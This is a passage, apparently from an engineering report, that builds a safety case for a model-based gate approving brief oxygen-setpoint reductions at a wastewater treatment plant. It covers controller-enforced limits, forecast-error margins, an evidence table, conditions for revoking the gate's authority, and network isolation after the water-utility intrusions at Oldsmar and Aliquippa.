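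In 2021 someone changed the sodium hydroxide setpoint at a drinking-water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, according to the county sheriff. An operator noticed and reversed the change. The sheriff called it an intrusion, but a former city manager later said it was an employee's mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. One remedy, a hard limit on the setpoint, would reject a 111-fold increase in either case.

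In 2023, attackers disabled a controller at a station that regulates water pressure in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the utility switched to manual operation. Manual operation works only if staff are present and still know how to run the equipment. A plant that uses a gate to reduce its night shift may therefore lose the staff it would need in such an attack.

The safest arrangement keeps the model off the control network. A one-way link can copy plant data to the model's computer without letting anything travel back. Operators can then enter the settings by hand, as at Durham. If a plant later automates this step, the connection should accept only a single setpoint within fixed limits. Anyone who took over the model could then propose only settings that the plant already allows.

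### A safety case for a lower oxygen setpoint

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Consider a plant that normally runs at an oxygen setpoint of 1.5 milligrams per litre and wants a gate to approve short reductions without an engineer's review. The claim could be:

In dry weather, with all tanks in service and all sensors within tolerance, ammonium will exceed 5 milligrams per litre during or soon after fewer than 1% of approved reductions.

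The plant's controller, not the model, enforces the permitted range:

- The setpoint never goes below 1.3.
- A reduction lasts at most four hours and happens at most once a day.
- It can start only if measured ammonium is below 3.
- The controller restores 1.5 at the end of the four hours, or earlier if ammonium reaches 4.

Four hours is also the longest plan for which the segment check worked on BSM2, if the steps there are 15 minutes long. The daily limit keeps short reductions from adding up to weeks of low oxygen.

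With such a small change, the plant does not have to rely on the model to predict the effect of lowering oxygen. By the Monod equation, lowering the oxygen setpoint from 1.5 to 1.3 milligrams per litre slows nitrification by only about 3%. If the tank converts 2 milligrams per litre of ammonium an hour, about 0.25 milligrams per litre more ammonium remains after four hours. The gate can therefore use the model to predict the ammonium peak under the usual setpoint, which is the kind of prediction that tests on plant records evaluate, and add a fixed allowance of 0.25 milligrams per litre.

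It also needs a margin for forecast error. If errors at the peak are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.82, the overall ammonium error of CCSS-RS, a 1% risk requires a margin of 1.9. The rule becomes:

approve if predicted peak at the usual setpoint + 0.25 + 1.9 is below 5

The gate then approves reductions only when the predicted peak is below about 2.8. The real margin could be larger, so the plant has to measure it using its own data.

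| What could go wrong | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model underestimates a load peak | Errors at peaks for the installed copy, in every season | Partial: average errors on complete records |
| Less air has a larger effect than the allowance | Randomised step tests between 1.3 and 1.5 | None; the allowance rests on an equation |
| Nitrous oxide rises | Sensor readings during those step tests | None; CCSS-RS predicted this gas poorly |
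| The support check passes an unsafe plan | Tests on unsafe plans in each kind of weather | Weak: it passed 17 unsafe plans at Avedøre |
| The segment check misses an error | Simulated plans of the same length | Partial: it caught half at 16 steps and none at 24 |
| A sensor drifts or sticks | Tests with those faults added to the data | None; the outage tests used blank readings |
| Operators stop checking | Trials with deliberate false approvals | None for this kind of gate |
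| More than 1% of approvals are unsafe | 299 independent approvals without a failure | At most 23 at Avedøre, three of them unsafe, and 15 at Agtrup |

Existing evidence could fill part of the first row, and it is a reason to claim no credit for the support and segment checks. The plant would have to produce nearly all the other evidence itself. Most of that could come from one programme of step tests and a live shadow trial. The tests with faulty sensors need only stored data, so they could start at once.

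While the gate is in use, staff would check the ammonium probe against a laboratory sample every week and against a second probe continuously. A reduction would end early if a nitrous-oxide sensor read above a fixed cut-off, because no available model predicts the gas well enough to replace the sensor. Engineers would also track the model's forecast errors, which reveal drift sooner than breaches do.

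The gate would lose its authority, and engineers would review every plan again, under any of these conditions:

- One serious breach, or two lesser ones within a block of 50 approvals.
- A difference of more than 0.5 milligrams per litre between the probe and the laboratory.
- A tank or a required sensor out of service.
- Retraining, or a process change that the trial did not cover.
- Any sign of unauthorised access to the model or its data.

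The controller can check some of these conditions automatically, but a named person should be responsible for the others. Restoring the gate's authority should require a deliberate decision rather than happen by default when an alarm clears.

### Arguments for and against the gate

The strongest reason to use a gate is that operators working without one have not been proven safe either. No plant requires its operators to make 299 approvals without a failure. People get tired, change shifts and forget which pump is out of service, while software applies the same checks at any hour. If operators working alone let through 2% of unsafe plans and a gate reduced that to 1%, a plant that waited for perfect evidence would be accepting the higher rate until it arrived.

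Refusals and fixed rules also have drawbacks. A minimum oxygen setpoint chosen for the worst morning of the year wastes air on most nights. A good gate could distinguish between these conditions and let the plant save electricity when the load is low.

But the savings from a cautious gate are small. If the water can hold 9 milligrams of oxygen per litre, lowering the oxygen level from 1.5 to 1.3 milligrams per litre reduces the air needed by about 2.6%. At a plant whose blowers use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a day, a four-hour reduction saves about 43 kilowatt-hours. At €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, one reduction every day saves about €1,600 a year, which would hardly pay for the extra laboratory samples. Lowering the level to 0.8 would save about three times as much, but the slowdown in nitrification would be five times as large, and the fixed allowance would be too large to use in place of a reliable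 model.

A model's mistakes are also harder to contain than an operator's misjudgement, which affects one shift, because a flaw in the model recurs whenever the same conditions do, in every plant that installs the same copy. Operators can also act on things that no sensor reports, such as foam on a tank or the sound of a blower failing.

The comparison with unaided operators is reasonable, but it would require a long trial. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the rate of unsafe plans carried out, the trial would need about 2,300 plans with the gate and as many without it. At one plan a day under each arrangement, that would take more than six years.
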